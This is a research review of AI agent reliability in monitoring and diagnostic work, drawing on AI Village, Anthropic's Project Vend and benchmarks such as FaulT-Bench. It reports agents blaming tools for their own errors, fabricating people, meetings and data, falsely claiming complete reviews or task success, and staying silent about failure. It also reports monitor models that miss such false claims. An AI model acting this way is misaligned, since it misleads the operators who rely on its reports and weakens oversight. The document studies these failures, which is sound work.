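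The belief also spread to other agents. Kozobarich and Horwitz saw Claude agents, usually the steadiest in the group, stop attempting tasks because Gemini's technical-sounding reports had convinced them that the environment was broken. Tekofsky confirms from the staff's side that Gemini's claims led other agents to doubt their own computers. Once several agents shared the belief, staff found it harder to correct. The agents once spent a day searching for a document they had invented, and when staff told them it did not exist, they called the correction gaslighting. Kozobarich notes that the long search in their logs proved only that they had searched. For the same reason, matching fault reports from five agents that read each other's messages are not five independent observations.

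Other agents can also talk an agent out of a false belief. By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" about an intelligent adversary that it believed was working through its computer. Staff asked the other agents in the Village to help. Several told Gemini that it might be wrong and advised it not to dismantle its firewall. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), Gemini then disproved the theory by running basic network tests itself. The conversation took nine minutes, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, and the correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later.

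The same post adds that the agent went straight back to misclicking, and that it now called everything it had blamed on the adversary a bug. The habit remained months later. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile updated in November 2026, reports that the retraction did not last. It also reports that the agent twice panicked about losing all its code repositories after misreading the output of the command that lists them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, once announced "CONFIRMED SABOTAGE" because of a misleading comparison of two versions of some code. The model took the blame the next morning, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The mistake therefore persists in a newer model, although in this instance the correction came within a day and without weeks of argument.

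### A shopkeeper writes to security

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried the vending machine idea in a real office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the trial, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for Anthropic's employees for about a month under the name Claudius.

On 31 March 2025 Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, to sign a contract. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

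The episode fits this view only in part, because it began with a fabrication rather than a wrong click. The ending fits better. Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day, and its notes then recorded a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, it learned there that, as a joke, someone had modified it to believe it was a person. It gave this explanation to the staff and went back to work. Claudius had blamed its confusion on other people, and the false explanation seems to have helped end that confusion.

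Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It acknowledges that parts of the set-up were deceptive. For example, Claudius's instructions said it was using email, but it was actually using the chat program Slack. An agent that finds its tools do not match their description has some reason to suspect a problem, even if it reports the wrong one.

### Why blame the system?

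The simplest explanation is that these agents see the screen badly, but this explains only part of their behavior. It accounts for many of the original mistakes in the Village, where staff watched Gemini 2.5 Pro click in the wrong places. Tekofsky calls work with windows and buttons a weak point, especially for models from early 2025. An agent that doesn't see that it missed a button knows only that nothing happened, and a broken button would explain that. Poor vision doesn't explain why agents in Vending-Bench, which worked entirely in text, treated an early stock check as a system failure, why Gemini 2.5 Pro misread a plain list of repositories, or why an agent would write to the FBI.

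A second possibility is that the models imitate complaints in their training text. People post online about software failures far more often than about clicking the wrong thing, so a model continuing a story about a button that doesn't work may well blame a bug. The style of the reports fits this idea. The Claude 3.5 Haiku agent's letters read like an angry customer's, and the mock crime entries had the layout of official records. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) adds that agents' language grew more extreme over time as models interacted with themselves and with each other, as one would expect if each message set the tone for the next.

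The evidence for imitation is still indirect, and some of it counts against the idea. In the summer of 2025, Gemini became known for blaming itself. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* describes a failed coding session in which it called itself "an absolute fool". Windows Central's *Google Gemini calls itself a disgrace to coders* reports that Logan Kilpatrick of Google attributed this self-reproach to an "infinite looping bug". Programmers write plenty of self-reproach online too, so imitation can explain why an agent blames itself as well as why it blames the system. It does not predict which the agent will do, which makes it hard to test.

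The most worrying reading, that the agents know they are at fault and make excuses, has the weakest evidence. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, found no case among 16 models in which an agent stated an intention to lie in its written reasoning and then lied. A later, larger review of 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning found 64 cases in which agents stated an intent to fabricate. But these agents invented web addresses or claimed actions they had never taken to cover gaps in their work, not to blame the computer for a fault. Tekofsky also named Gemini 2.5 Pro the most honest agent in the Village so far. That verdict rested partly on only seven truthful emails, but it is some evidence against the view that the bug reports were lies.

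Kozobarich and Horwitz made one observation that supports the suspicion. Gemini's displayed reasoning had begun to treat problems as simple misclicks, while its chat messages still reported bugs. If the displayed reasoning were the model's own, this would look like concealment. But they suspect that it is a summary written by a separate, smaller model. If so, the cheerful tone and the talk of misclicks could come from the summariser. Without the original reasoning, nobody outside Google can tell which explanation is right.

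On the present evidence, poor perception explains many of the first mistakes in the Village, and the agents' own accumulated messages explain much of the persistence. The step in between is the least understood, when an agent sees an unexpected result and concludes that the system is broken rather than that it may have made a mistake. Binksmith's remark that two models were especially prone to this suggests that models differ, but a fair comparison would need to run several models in the same harness with the same memory.

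### When the complaint is true

Defenders of the agents can point out that the tools did break. AI Digest's editors confirm the terminal fault in the summer of 2025. In AI Digest's *Holiday*, Gemini spent three days debugging the Firefox browser from the command line and finally fixed the fault in its interface, which suggests the fault was real. The November 2026 profile describes Gemini's difficulties with the browser and with typing as real, but adds that it blamed the tool before checking.

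Andon Labs had a similar case with one of its real vending machines. Customers wanted refunds, which the company's staff handled by hand, and the staff had not replied for more than 30 minutes. The agent in charge, which ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote pages with capital letters about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and the permanent destruction of its payment system. It was right about the delay, and a manager who dismissed the message because of its tone would have left the customers waiting.

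These cases weaken the view as a general rule. Binksmith's "vast majority" is a judgement based on many hours of watching the agents, not a count. Nobody has published a list showing which of the 26 bugs were real, and some could have been. A better test would give an agent the same error message many times, with the agent's own input causing the error in half the runs and a real fault causing it in the other half, and record how often the agent blamed the system in each case.

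Agents in the Village have also gone wrong by assuming the opposite. In a game with secret saboteurs, the other players voted out an agent running in Claude Code after it suffered a technical failure. A Village administrator told them the next day that the failure had been real. They acknowledged this but let the vote stand. According to Kozobarich, one of them wrote in its memory that the agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

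## Third view: the task pushes the agent to find a problem

An agent can read clean inputs, use its tools correctly and still raise a false alarm because its task is to look for trouble. On this view, the pressure to find a problem may come from the agent's standing instructions, from a person who reports a fault, or from not knowing what the system looks like when it is healthy. If so, operators would prevent more false alarms by rewriting the task than by cleaning the context.

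### An instruction not to stay silent

On 22 December 2025 Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, added a section on heartbeats, headed "Be Proactive!", to the template for each agent's rules file. From then on, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* (2025) included this line about the all-clear token, HEARTBEAT_OK: "don't just reply HEARTBEAT_OK every time. Use heartbeats productively!" Steinberger explained the aim in a note on the change: "Baby agents should check in 2-4x daily, not just HEARTBEAT_OK".

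At first, the prompt that started each heartbeat also encouraged the agent to find something to do. In early January, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), it included instructions to consider outstanding tasks and sometimes check up on the human during the day. On 16 January, OpenClaw (2026) switched to the prompt that permits silence and forbids repeating old tasks. But the rules file kept the earlier line, which appeared directly above the new prompt in the April version that Wilson and colleagues used for their thirteen agents. An agent with the default set-up therefore read both at every heartbeat.

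An agent could satisfy both by tidying its notes and then replying HEARTBEAT_OK. But the file also listed reasons to write to the owner, and one of them applied even if nothing had happened, as long as more than eight hours had passed since the agent last wrote. The reasons to stay quiet included "nothing new since last check" and the hours from 23:00 to 08:00. That quiet period lasted nine hours, so an agent that respected it began every day with the eight-hour condition already met. If nothing had happened overnight, the agent had a reason to write and a reason to stay quiet, and the file did not rank them.

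A message sent for this reason need not be a false alarm. A personal assistant can mention the weather or a meeting that afternoon, both of which were on the template's list of things to check. An agent that watches only server logs has nothing to report except faults, so under the same pressure to write, it would probably report a harmless warning. This is an inference from the wording, since nobody has counted how many false alarms the line caused.

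The nearest evidence comes from Wilson and colleagues, who gave four of their agents opposite rules for a social network. Two agents had the rule "better to engage than stay silent", and two had "When in doubt, do not act." In each pair, one agent kept its memory between sessions and the other did not. With memory, the bold agent was active in eight communities and the cautious one in four. Without memory, the bold agent was active in five and the cautious one in eleven. The results suggest that a general instruction about when to speak has unpredictable effects, but each condition had only one agent. All four agents also shared a checklist that required them to comment on posts in every session, which limited how cautious they could be.

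The current version of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* no longer includes the line against replying HEARTBEAT_OK. It keeps the eight-hour condition but adds a rule that the agent should stay quiet when reasons to write and reasons for silence both apply. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, an agent can also record a meaningful result in the job's history without sending a message, so a minor observation need not become an alert. The same update removed a filter that had held back duplicate heartbeat messages, so an agent that repeats a false alarm every half hour may now reach the owner every time.

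The rival framework Hermes has a "Don't-invent-work guard", which Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes as text in the heartbeat prompt that tells the agent to reply briefly and stop when nothing meaningful has changed. The guard and OpenClaw's revisions show that developers take the risk of needless activity seriously, but they don't show how large the risk was or how much the new wording reduced it.

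### When a person reports a fault that does not exist

A person telling an agent that something is broken pushes it to find a problem more strongly than a general instruction to be useful does. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to such claims in 200 scenarios on eight emulated computer networks, in which real routing software ran on virtual devices. Each scenario came with a ticket, the written report that a help desk passes to an engineer.

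In 80 scenarios the network had a real fault and the ticket described it accurately. In 48 the fault was real but the ticket named the wrong device or cause. In the other 72 the network was healthy but the ticket reported a fault. One of these false tickets reported that a site's gateway, its link to the rest of the network, dropped out at random for a few seconds, and suggested that a router port was failing. In fact the gateway answered every test message and the port was stable.

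Three agents worked through all the scenarios three times, with the same 22 diagnostic tools and a limit of 20 turns:

- Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no extra help.
- SADE, which several of the same researchers had designed, ran on the same model but added playbooks for families of faults and some helper scripts.
- ReAct ran on GPT-5 in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls.

Misleading tickets did little harm when the network had a real fault. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents averaged 0.932 with accurate tickets, 0.957 when the ticket blamed the wrong device and 0.911 when it gave the wrong cause. They found a stopped program or a missing route and dropped the ticket's explanation. On healthy networks, the average fell to 0.820. Of the runs on these networks in which each agent gave an answer, SADE reported a fault in 24%, ReAct in 16% and Claude Code in 11%.

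The agents gave up a ticket's claims about the device and the cause quite easily, but found it harder to give up the claim that something was wrong. In the logs, they correctly disproved the reported symptom, then kept probing until they found a real but harmless feature of the network, which they named as the root cause. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the agents lack a criterion for deciding, on the evidence, that no fault exists. A real fault ends the search, typically after 13 to 18 tool calls, but a healthy network has no such stopping point, so the agent searches longer and has more chances to come across something odd.

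The comparison between SADE and Claude Code is useful because both used the same model. SADE's playbooks gave it more kinds of fault to look for, and on the ordinary tickets it reported more than twice as many false faults as Claude Code. It also scored slightly lower on the real faults, 0.912 against 0.942. SADE's investigations of healthy networks received the highest marks of the three for sound reasoning, so sloppy work does not explain its false reports. An agent can investigate methodically, cite only genuine observations and still be wrong to call one of them a fault.

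The answer form may have added to the pressure. Each agent had to state whether an anomaly existed, which device was at fault, what the root cause was and how to fix it. The last three fields make sense only if there is a fault. Tseng and colleagues did not test a different form, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Vague complaints and confident ones

Tseng and colleagues also rewrote each of the 72 false tickets in five styles without changing the network. The table shows the share of answered runs in which the agent reported a fault on a healthy network.

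| Style of the false ticket | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: technical, suspects a cause | 24% | 11% | 16% | 17% |
| Layperson, certain of the cause | 20% | 7% | 20% | 16% |
| The same layperson, no longer certain | 28% | 51% | 32% | 35% |
| As above, with device names and addresses removed | 34% | 74% | 45% | 47% |
| Apologetic layperson, suggests no cause | 32% | 20% | 39% | 31% |
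| The apologetic report in a demanding tone | 27% | 19% | 37% | 28% |

The agents reported a false fault in 16% of runs when the layperson was certain of the cause, and in 35% when the layperson was not. Research on sycophancy might suggest the opposite, since it has found that models tend to go along with users who are confidently wrong. The difference is probably because an agent can test a definite claim and refute it. If the layperson blames a particular port, the agent can check it and find it working, but no single test can settle a complaint that "something" keeps cutting out.

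The rewrites changed more than the layperson's confidence. The certain layperson demanded a specific repair, while the uncertain one asked someone to take a look, which is more open-ended. When Tseng and colleagues changed only the tone, from apologetic to demanding, false reports fell by just three percentage points. The openness of the request may therefore matter more than the requester's confidence.

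Claude Code's 74% can also mislead, because it excludes runs that ended without an answer. On the tickets without names or addresses, Claude Code often kept searching until it ran out of turns, which happened in 49% of its runs, while ReAct nearly always gave an answer. Across all runs on those tickets, Claude Code reported a false fault in about 38%, slightly less than ReAct's 41%.

The researchers invented the tickets instead of using real help-desk reports, and another language model graded the answers. Both base models are now older ones. The main limit for routine monitoring is that a ticket prompted every one of these alarms, so the figures show how readily agents accept the premise that a fault exists, not how often they would invent one unprompted.

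In NIKA, an earlier benchmark whose tools Tseng and colleagues adapted, agents start without a ticket, but the network always contains a fault. Neither test covers a healthy network with no ticket, which is the usual situation in a scheduled check. An instruction to look for "anything urgent" resembles the vaguest tickets because it gives the agent no specific claim to disprove. But it doesn't assert that a fault exists, so the rate of false alarms could be much lower.

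### Not knowing what normal looks like

The agents reported features that really existed, but mistook them for faults. Before running the tests, Tseng and colleagues listed the intentional restrictions on each network, such as blocked access between certain offices, so that they would not count these as faults. The agents got only the ticket and an overview of the devices and their connections. When one office cannot reach another, the failed connection can look much the same whether an administrator blocked it or a router lost a route. An engineer new to the company would have the same difficulty, but could ask a colleague.

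*Post-Mortem*, by the pseudonymous practitioner agenticfieldnotes, describes a similar mistake in routine monitoring. An agent with read-only access to a company's advertising campaigns wrote a daily brief for their operator. One day the brief's top item was a "campaign setup error" across a whole family of campaigns. The agent reported that each campaign was showing a product's advertisement to people who were already looking at that product.

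The campaigns were set up correctly. Each was named after a popular "hub" product but advertised less popular products on that product's page. A campaign named after a coffee machine, for example, might advertise filters on the coffee machine's page. The agent had retrieved the right data, but it inferred the advertised product from the campaign's name rather than from the separate field that recorded it.

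The operator remembered building the campaigns the other way round and asked about it. A two-minute check of the two product fields settled the question. One of the supposedly faulty campaigns was doing well. Another was inefficient, which may have made the supposed set-up error more plausible. Nobody had changed any campaign, because the agent could only make recommendations.

This case is closer to a scheduled check than the network tests were, because no one had suggested to the agent that anything was wrong. The agent misread real evidence rather than fabricating it. The format of the brief may have contributed, since a ranked list of findings always has something at the top, even when nothing deserves the operator's attention. But agenticfieldnotes attributes the error to the inference from the name, and one anonymised case cannot show how much the format mattered or how many of the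 agent's other briefs were right.

The operator added a permanent note to the agent's memory, telling it to compare the advertised product with the targeted product and report self-targeting only if they are the same. This should prevent the false alarm without hiding real self-targeting, because the two fields match whenever the fault exists. The note doesn't cover other conventions that the operator knows and the agent does not. A company would have to write those down too, and people often don't realise that a convention needs explaining until somebody misunderstands it.

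### Practice on systems that are always broken

One hypothesis is that an agent keeps looking for a fault after disproving the one in the ticket because it has learned from tasks that always had a fault to find.

Suppose that a model practises on diagnosis tasks and gets one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Let q be the probability that the system has a fault, given what the agent has seen so far, and let g be the probability that the agent names the right fault if there is one. Then

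expected score for naming a fault = q × g

expected score for "nothing is wrong" = 1 − q

Naming a fault has a higher expected score whenever q is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + g). If the agent would name the right fault half the time (g = 0.5), it should name one only when the probability of a fault is above two-thirds. But if every practice system is broken, q is always 1, so "nothing is wrong" never earns a point and even a wild guess has a higher expected score. Training would then favour guessing. On a healthy server that an agent checks 48 times a day, q is close to zero, and the same habit would produce false alarms all day.

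Many tests of such agents do have this structure. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that keep online services running, has 90 problems, and each creates a failure that the agent must diagnose and repair. The benchmark adds noise to make the problems more realistic, but every problem still contains a fault. Tseng and colleagues point out that a benchmark built this way cannot reward an agent for answering "nothing is wrong".

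A benchmark, however, tests agents and does not itself train them. It could still shape them if developers trained models on similar tasks, or tried several prompts and playbooks and kept whichever scored best. SADE's results fit that idea, since its playbooks describe faults and it reported more false faults than Claude Code did with the ordinary tickets. The results don't prove it, because the playbooks affect what the agent reads during a run and could lead to false reports without any training.

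Other evidence counts against a strong version of the hypothesis. With the ordinary tickets, the three agents correctly found nothing wrong in 76% to 89% of their answered runs on healthy networks, so they had not learned to always report a problem. Tseng and colleagues also cite research in which models, including larger ones, attempt questions that have no valid answer. If models do this with many kinds of questions, the cause may be a general habit of supplying an answer rather than practice on broken systems.

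A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same faults, add healthy systems to the training tasks of only one, and compare how often each reports a fault in a healthy system. No such experiment appears to have been published, but benchmark designers have started to include healthy systems. *DevOps-Gym* (2026), which covers several stages of software maintenance, has 30 monitoring tasks, some of which have no anomaly to find. Its main score is overall accuracy, which combines false alarms with missed faults, so a developer would need separate results for the healthy systems to tell the two apart.

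### The cost of a quieter agent

The main objection to easing the pressure is that an agent with less reason to speak may also keep quiet about real faults. OpenClaw's current rules show how this could happen. Suppose an agent notices at 2 a.m. that a disk is 90% full. This isn't urgent, so the agent stays quiet until morning, as the rules require. At 8 a.m. the disk is still 90% full, but that is no longer new, and the agent is also supposed to stay quiet when nothing is new. Unless the agent made a note to raise the matter later, the owner may not hear about the disk until it is full.

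Instructions to report only changes carry a similar risk. Wei Wu's assistant could not write its backups for 60 days. A check that reported only changes might have included the failure on the first day and omitted it on the other 59, because nothing had changed since the day before. Repeated reminders would have been more useful to Wu.

The network tests give some evidence that an agent can raise fewer false alarms without missing more real faults. With the ordinary tickets, Claude Code reported the fewest false faults and also had the highest score on real ones, while SADE did worst on both. But this compares different agents, and telling a single agent to be more reluctant to report faults could have quite a different effect. The real faults also came with a ticket announcing them, so the agents never had to decide on their own whether to report a problem.

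Telling an agent to stay quiet when in doubt eases the pressure to find a problem, but it can suppress true alarms as well as false ones. The advertising operator's rule is safer because it specifies what evidence a report needs without making the agent less willing to report. An operator could also specify what evidence shows that all is well. A backup check, for instance, could define success as a complete copy with today's date and a size close to yesterday's, and require an alert if any of these conditions is not met. The agent would then have a reason to stop looking when the backup is fine, and it would no longer stay silent by default when it cannot tell.

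## Fourth view: agents report too few problems, not too many

The first three views start from an alarm that somebody received. An owner can investigate a false alarm, but has no alarm to investigate when an agent overlooks a fault or wrongly reports that all is well. On the fourth view, missed faults and false reassurances are the larger danger, even before anyone compares the harm each kind of error does. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) traced four fabrications, two of which were false good news.

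### Faults with and without an error message

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, broke agents' tools on purpose and recorded whether the agents noticed. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. In most runs one tool call went wrong, in one of four ways:

- The call timed out.
- The tool disappeared, and the agent got a message that it was unavailable.
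- The tool rejected the call, as if one of its parameters had a new name.
- The call appeared to succeed but returned a wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

Only the wrong value came without an error message. Another model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, then read the call, the result and the agent's next words, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

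When there was an error message, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs, and the rates for the three kinds of error differed by less than a percentage point. When there was only a wrong value, they did so in 58.8% of runs. In some of the runs where agents missed the wrong value, they smoothed over the inconsistency in what they told the user. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and not to the content of the result.

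Agents most often missed faults that produce no error message, such as a backup that finishes normally but is half its usual size. This is bad for monitoring, because an agent would be more useful for these faults than for ones that produce an error message, which ordinary software can already detect.

The experiment also included runs with no fault, and their results weaken the fourth view. In 26.8% of these runs, agents treated the correct result of a successful call as a problem. The same group of agents missed about four in ten wrong values in the runs with faults.

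The 26.8% figure comes from agents in the middle of a task, not from scheduled checks, and it could include passing remarks that something looked odd, even if no warning reached a user. Kraishan excluded runs in which the simulation itself produced a real error, such as a failed login. But the judging model's labels matched a human's on only 86% of the cases both labelled, so some of the apparent false alarms may be labelling mistakes by the model.

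The no-fault runs also make the detection figures look worse. An agent that complains about a quarter of healthy results will sometimes complain about a faulty one by luck. Let d be the share of wrong values that agents really detect, and suppose that they complain about the rest at the no-fault rate. Then

58.8% = d + (1 − d) × 26.8%

which gives d ≈ 44%. The same calculation gives about 88% for faults with an error message. On this rough estimate, agents really detected fewer than half of the wrong values.

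For two of the models, Kraishan added an instruction to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. The instruction changed neither detection nor false alarms.

### Partial data and outright denials

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* followed agents through to their final answers. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, but the full table came to $48,750. The study counts any wrong or unsupported value as a fabrication, so this total qualified even though the agent added real numbers correctly. The run was also a missed failure, because the agent didn't mention the missing rows.

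Agents fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs when a fault returned partial data, 15.3% when the system refused access to a file, and 13.2% when it demanded a login. These faults did not all occur in the same tasks, so the researchers also ran a controlled version that changed only what the tool returned. Fabrication was still less common with a denial (16.0% of runs) or a valid but empty result (19.8%) than with partial data (35.2%).

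The researchers also tried instructing agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when the system had refused access. It did not fall when the agents had partial data (38% before, 40% after), because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed.

### False all-clears

An empty result can be more misleading in monitoring than in other work, because in monitoring it often means that all is well. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent that answered questions about a simulated factory. A user asked about defects at the bonding station. The database listed this station as S4, but the agent guessed the name "BOND-1" and searched for it. The search returned no rows, and the agent reported that quality at the station was excellent, although the station had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

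A wrong name can lead to a false alarm or a false all-clear, depending on how the system responds to a name it doesn't recognise. In the made-up backup check, a wrong folder name produced an error message, which led to a false alarm. The factory database returned an empty list, as it would for a station with no defects, and the agent gave a false all-clear.

Chethan then asked the same model, Qwen3-32B, 72 ordinary questions about six simulated sites. It invented a name in 31 cases. According to the paper's text, 27 of these returned an empty result, which the agent took to mean that there was no data or no problem, and the other four caused database errors. The paper's table seems to count the empty results separately from the invented names, so the overlap is unclear. When the tool accepted only names from a list of real ones, the model invented none. The system described in the paper also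 rejects an unknown name and returns the valid ones, so the agent can correct itself.

An agent can also give a false all-clear by checking only part of what the user asked it to check. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review jobs, including a security audit and a check on whether a payments service was ready for release. The files in each job were short enough for every model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it, and agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs.

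The prompt asked agents to report how they had scoped the review. Yet in 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so the problem is not limited to older systems. An agent that reads three of five server logs and reports "all logs checked, no problems" would be making the same mistake.

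### When agents claim success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success in 9,876 conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers. After each conversation, a program compared the final state of the system with what the task required. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. In 616 of these, the agent claimed in its closing message that it had done something, such as processing a refund, when it had not.

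| Setting | Conversations | Failures | Failures with a false claim of success | Failures the agent admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% |

The rest were ambiguous. The paper's introduction gives a wider range for airline and retail (44–52%) than its results do. All of these figures are shares of failures. Among all conversations, false success occurred in about one in ten for airline and retail, and one in 270 for telecom.

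The main known difference between the settings is what the customer can do. In the airline and retail settings, only the agent can change the records, so the customer has to take the agent's word that a refund has gone through. In the telecom setting, the customer can check what the agent says. If the agent says a phone is back online, for example, the customer can look at the phone and reply that it isn't.

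Advani suggests that this independent check suppresses false success, but only as a hypothesis, because the data include just one setting with such a check and 15 false successes in it. How the check would work is also unclear. The labels depend on the closing message, so telecom agents may make just as many false claims earlier in the conversation and withdraw them when the customer objects. The customer would then be correcting the agent's errors without making it more careful. A scheduled check has no customer to object, so in this respect it is closer to the airline setting.

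An operator might ask a second model to read the agent's transcript and look for false claims. Advani tested five models in this role, with several prompts. The best combination of model and prompt would rate a conversation with a false success as more suspicious than one with a real success about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 83% on tasks it had not seen. The models tended to accept confident language as evidence that the agent had finished the job. These models are no longer the newest, but the result is a reason not to rely on one agent to monitor another solely by reading its messages.

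### The agent that never declared failure

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents on 361 desktop tasks, such as brightening an image in a presentation, and found that the more capable agent did not recognise its failures more often. The stronger agent combined several stages that all ran on qwen3.7-plus. The weaker one was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model.

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
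|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 | 113 |
| Tasks failed | 71 | 248 |
| Claims of completion | 331 | 214 |
| False claims of completion | 64 | 118 |
| Declarations of failure | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures. In six others it ran out of steps, and a content filter ended the last one. Kumar and colleagues write that capability improved the agent's work and "removed its willingness to report trouble". Still, 81% of the stronger agent's claims of completion were correct, compared with 45% of the weaker agent's.

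About nine in ten of the weaker agent's 142 declarations of failure were correct. Kumar and colleagues don't report this share, but it can be estimated from their other figures. The agent solved 113 tasks and claimed completion in 96 of them, so it solved 17 without claiming completion. Across all 361 runs, it claimed completion in 214 and declared failure in 142, which leaves five runs with neither. Any of those five may be among the 17 solved tasks, so between 12 and 17 declarations of failure were wrong and 125 to 130 were correct.

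The agent may not have volunteered the 142 declarations. It reached the limit of 100 steps in 147 runs, and it made no claim of completion in 147 runs. If these are largely the same runs, the agent made most of the declarations only as it ran out of steps, and they are weak evidence of how readily it would recognise a failure while it still had time to continue.

The stronger agent's silence may also be due to its setup. Before it started work, a separate stage checked whether each task was possible and correctly refused 20 of the 27 impossible ones. For the remaining tasks, the agent had instructions to declare failure only for unrecoverable errors and not to second-guess the earlier check, although the same prompt also included an instruction to declare failure as soon as it thought a task was impossible.

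In four of the seven impossible tasks that got past the check, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible but then deferred to the earlier decision. Here the instructions push an agent towards silence, which is the reverse of the third view. But they did not require it to claim success, and in 61 of the 64 false claims the agent mentioned no obstacle. The comparison therefore doesn't show that capability itself makes agents less willing to admit failure. To test that, researchers would have to run both models with the same prompt and stages.

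### One habit or a trade-off?

The fourth view is compatible with the other three, because an agent can raise false alarms and still miss real faults. Both errors could come from the habit of writing a fluent account of a text without checking whether the text is accurate. An agent with this habit will raise a false alarm when the text is wrongly alarming and miss a fault when the text is wrongly reassuring.

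Another possibility is that an agent has a threshold for reporting trouble, so fewer false alarms mean more missed failures. Kumar and colleagues built a monitor that works this way, as software separate from the agent. It checks for signs such as repeated actions and unusual screen changes, and raises an alarm when enough of them add up. At its strictest setting, it raised false alarms in 2.4% of successful runs and caught 28% of failures. At its loosest, it raised false alarms in 15.9% of successful runs and caught 61% of failures.

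*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* provides the best evidence for a shared habit. When the researchers stopped agents from reasoning in writing before they acted, the share of correct answers hardly changed, but fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and honest admissions of failure fell by about as much. Without written reasoning, agents more often accepted faulty data and built an answer on it. The factory agent's behavior is consistent with this explanation, since it never checked whether "BOND-1" existed.

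In the network tests by Tseng and colleagues, the agent with the fewest false alarms also did best on real faults, which is further evidence against a strict trade-off.

Other findings do look like a trade-off. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* first tried using a second model to reject fabricated answers. Its 118 rejections included 46 wrong answers and 39 correct ones, so it raised nearly as many false alarms as it caught errors. The weaker agent in the desktop tests also fits this pattern. It reported about half of its failures but also reported failure on at least 12 tasks it had solved, while the stronger agent did neither.

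A later version of the checker suggests that the trade-off can be avoided when answers can be compared with tool results. It mostly used ordinary code to compare the values in the final answer with what the tools had returned, and a model also intervened during the run after an error. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Suspicion alone had led the checker to reject good answers along with bad ones, but this comparison could tell many of them apart.

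The improvement had limits. One of the four models, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer correct answers as well as fewer fabrications. With partial data, fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because an answer based on half the rows agrees with the half that the tool returned. A checker can catch that error only if it has the expected row count.

The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Kraishan compared reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models treated faulty results as a problem less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. The study counted only what agents wrote, so the reasoning models may have noticed some faults and worked around them without comment. That would help complete a task, but in monitoring it would leave the operator unaware of the faults.

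The results for healthy runs could help separate the two explanations. If the reasoning models also reported problems less often in healthy runs, they may have a higher threshold for reporting, as the trade-off predicts. If they reported problems just as often, they were worse at distinguishing faulty results from healthy ones. Kraishan gives only one no-fault rate for all the models combined, but has released the scored data, so other researchers could make the comparison.

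## How often do false alarms happen, and how can they be counted?

Kraishan found a false-alarm rate of 26.8%, and Tseng and colleagues found rates of 11% to 24% on healthy networks, but the agents they tested were in the middle of other tasks or had a ticket claiming there was a fault. Neither result shows how often an agent that checks a server every half hour will raise a false alarm. Nobody appears to have published a rate for agents that check their own healthy systems unprompted. Several teams have measured something close to it, but their results range from 2% to well over half.

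### One agent, several rates

Reported false-alarm rates differ partly because people count different things. An agent that wrongly raises the alarm in 1% of its checks on a healthy server will, at 48 checks a day, send a false alarm about every other day. If one check in a thousand coincides with a real fault, and the agent reports nine in ten of these faults, then in 100,000 checks it sends 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 1% false-alarm rate, counted per check on a healthy server, even though about 92% of the agent's alarms are false.

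The count also depends on how repeats are treated. An agent that rereads an outdated alert at every check may report the same full disk 48 times in a day. The owner could count each message as a false alarm, or count all 48 as one because they come from the same mistake.

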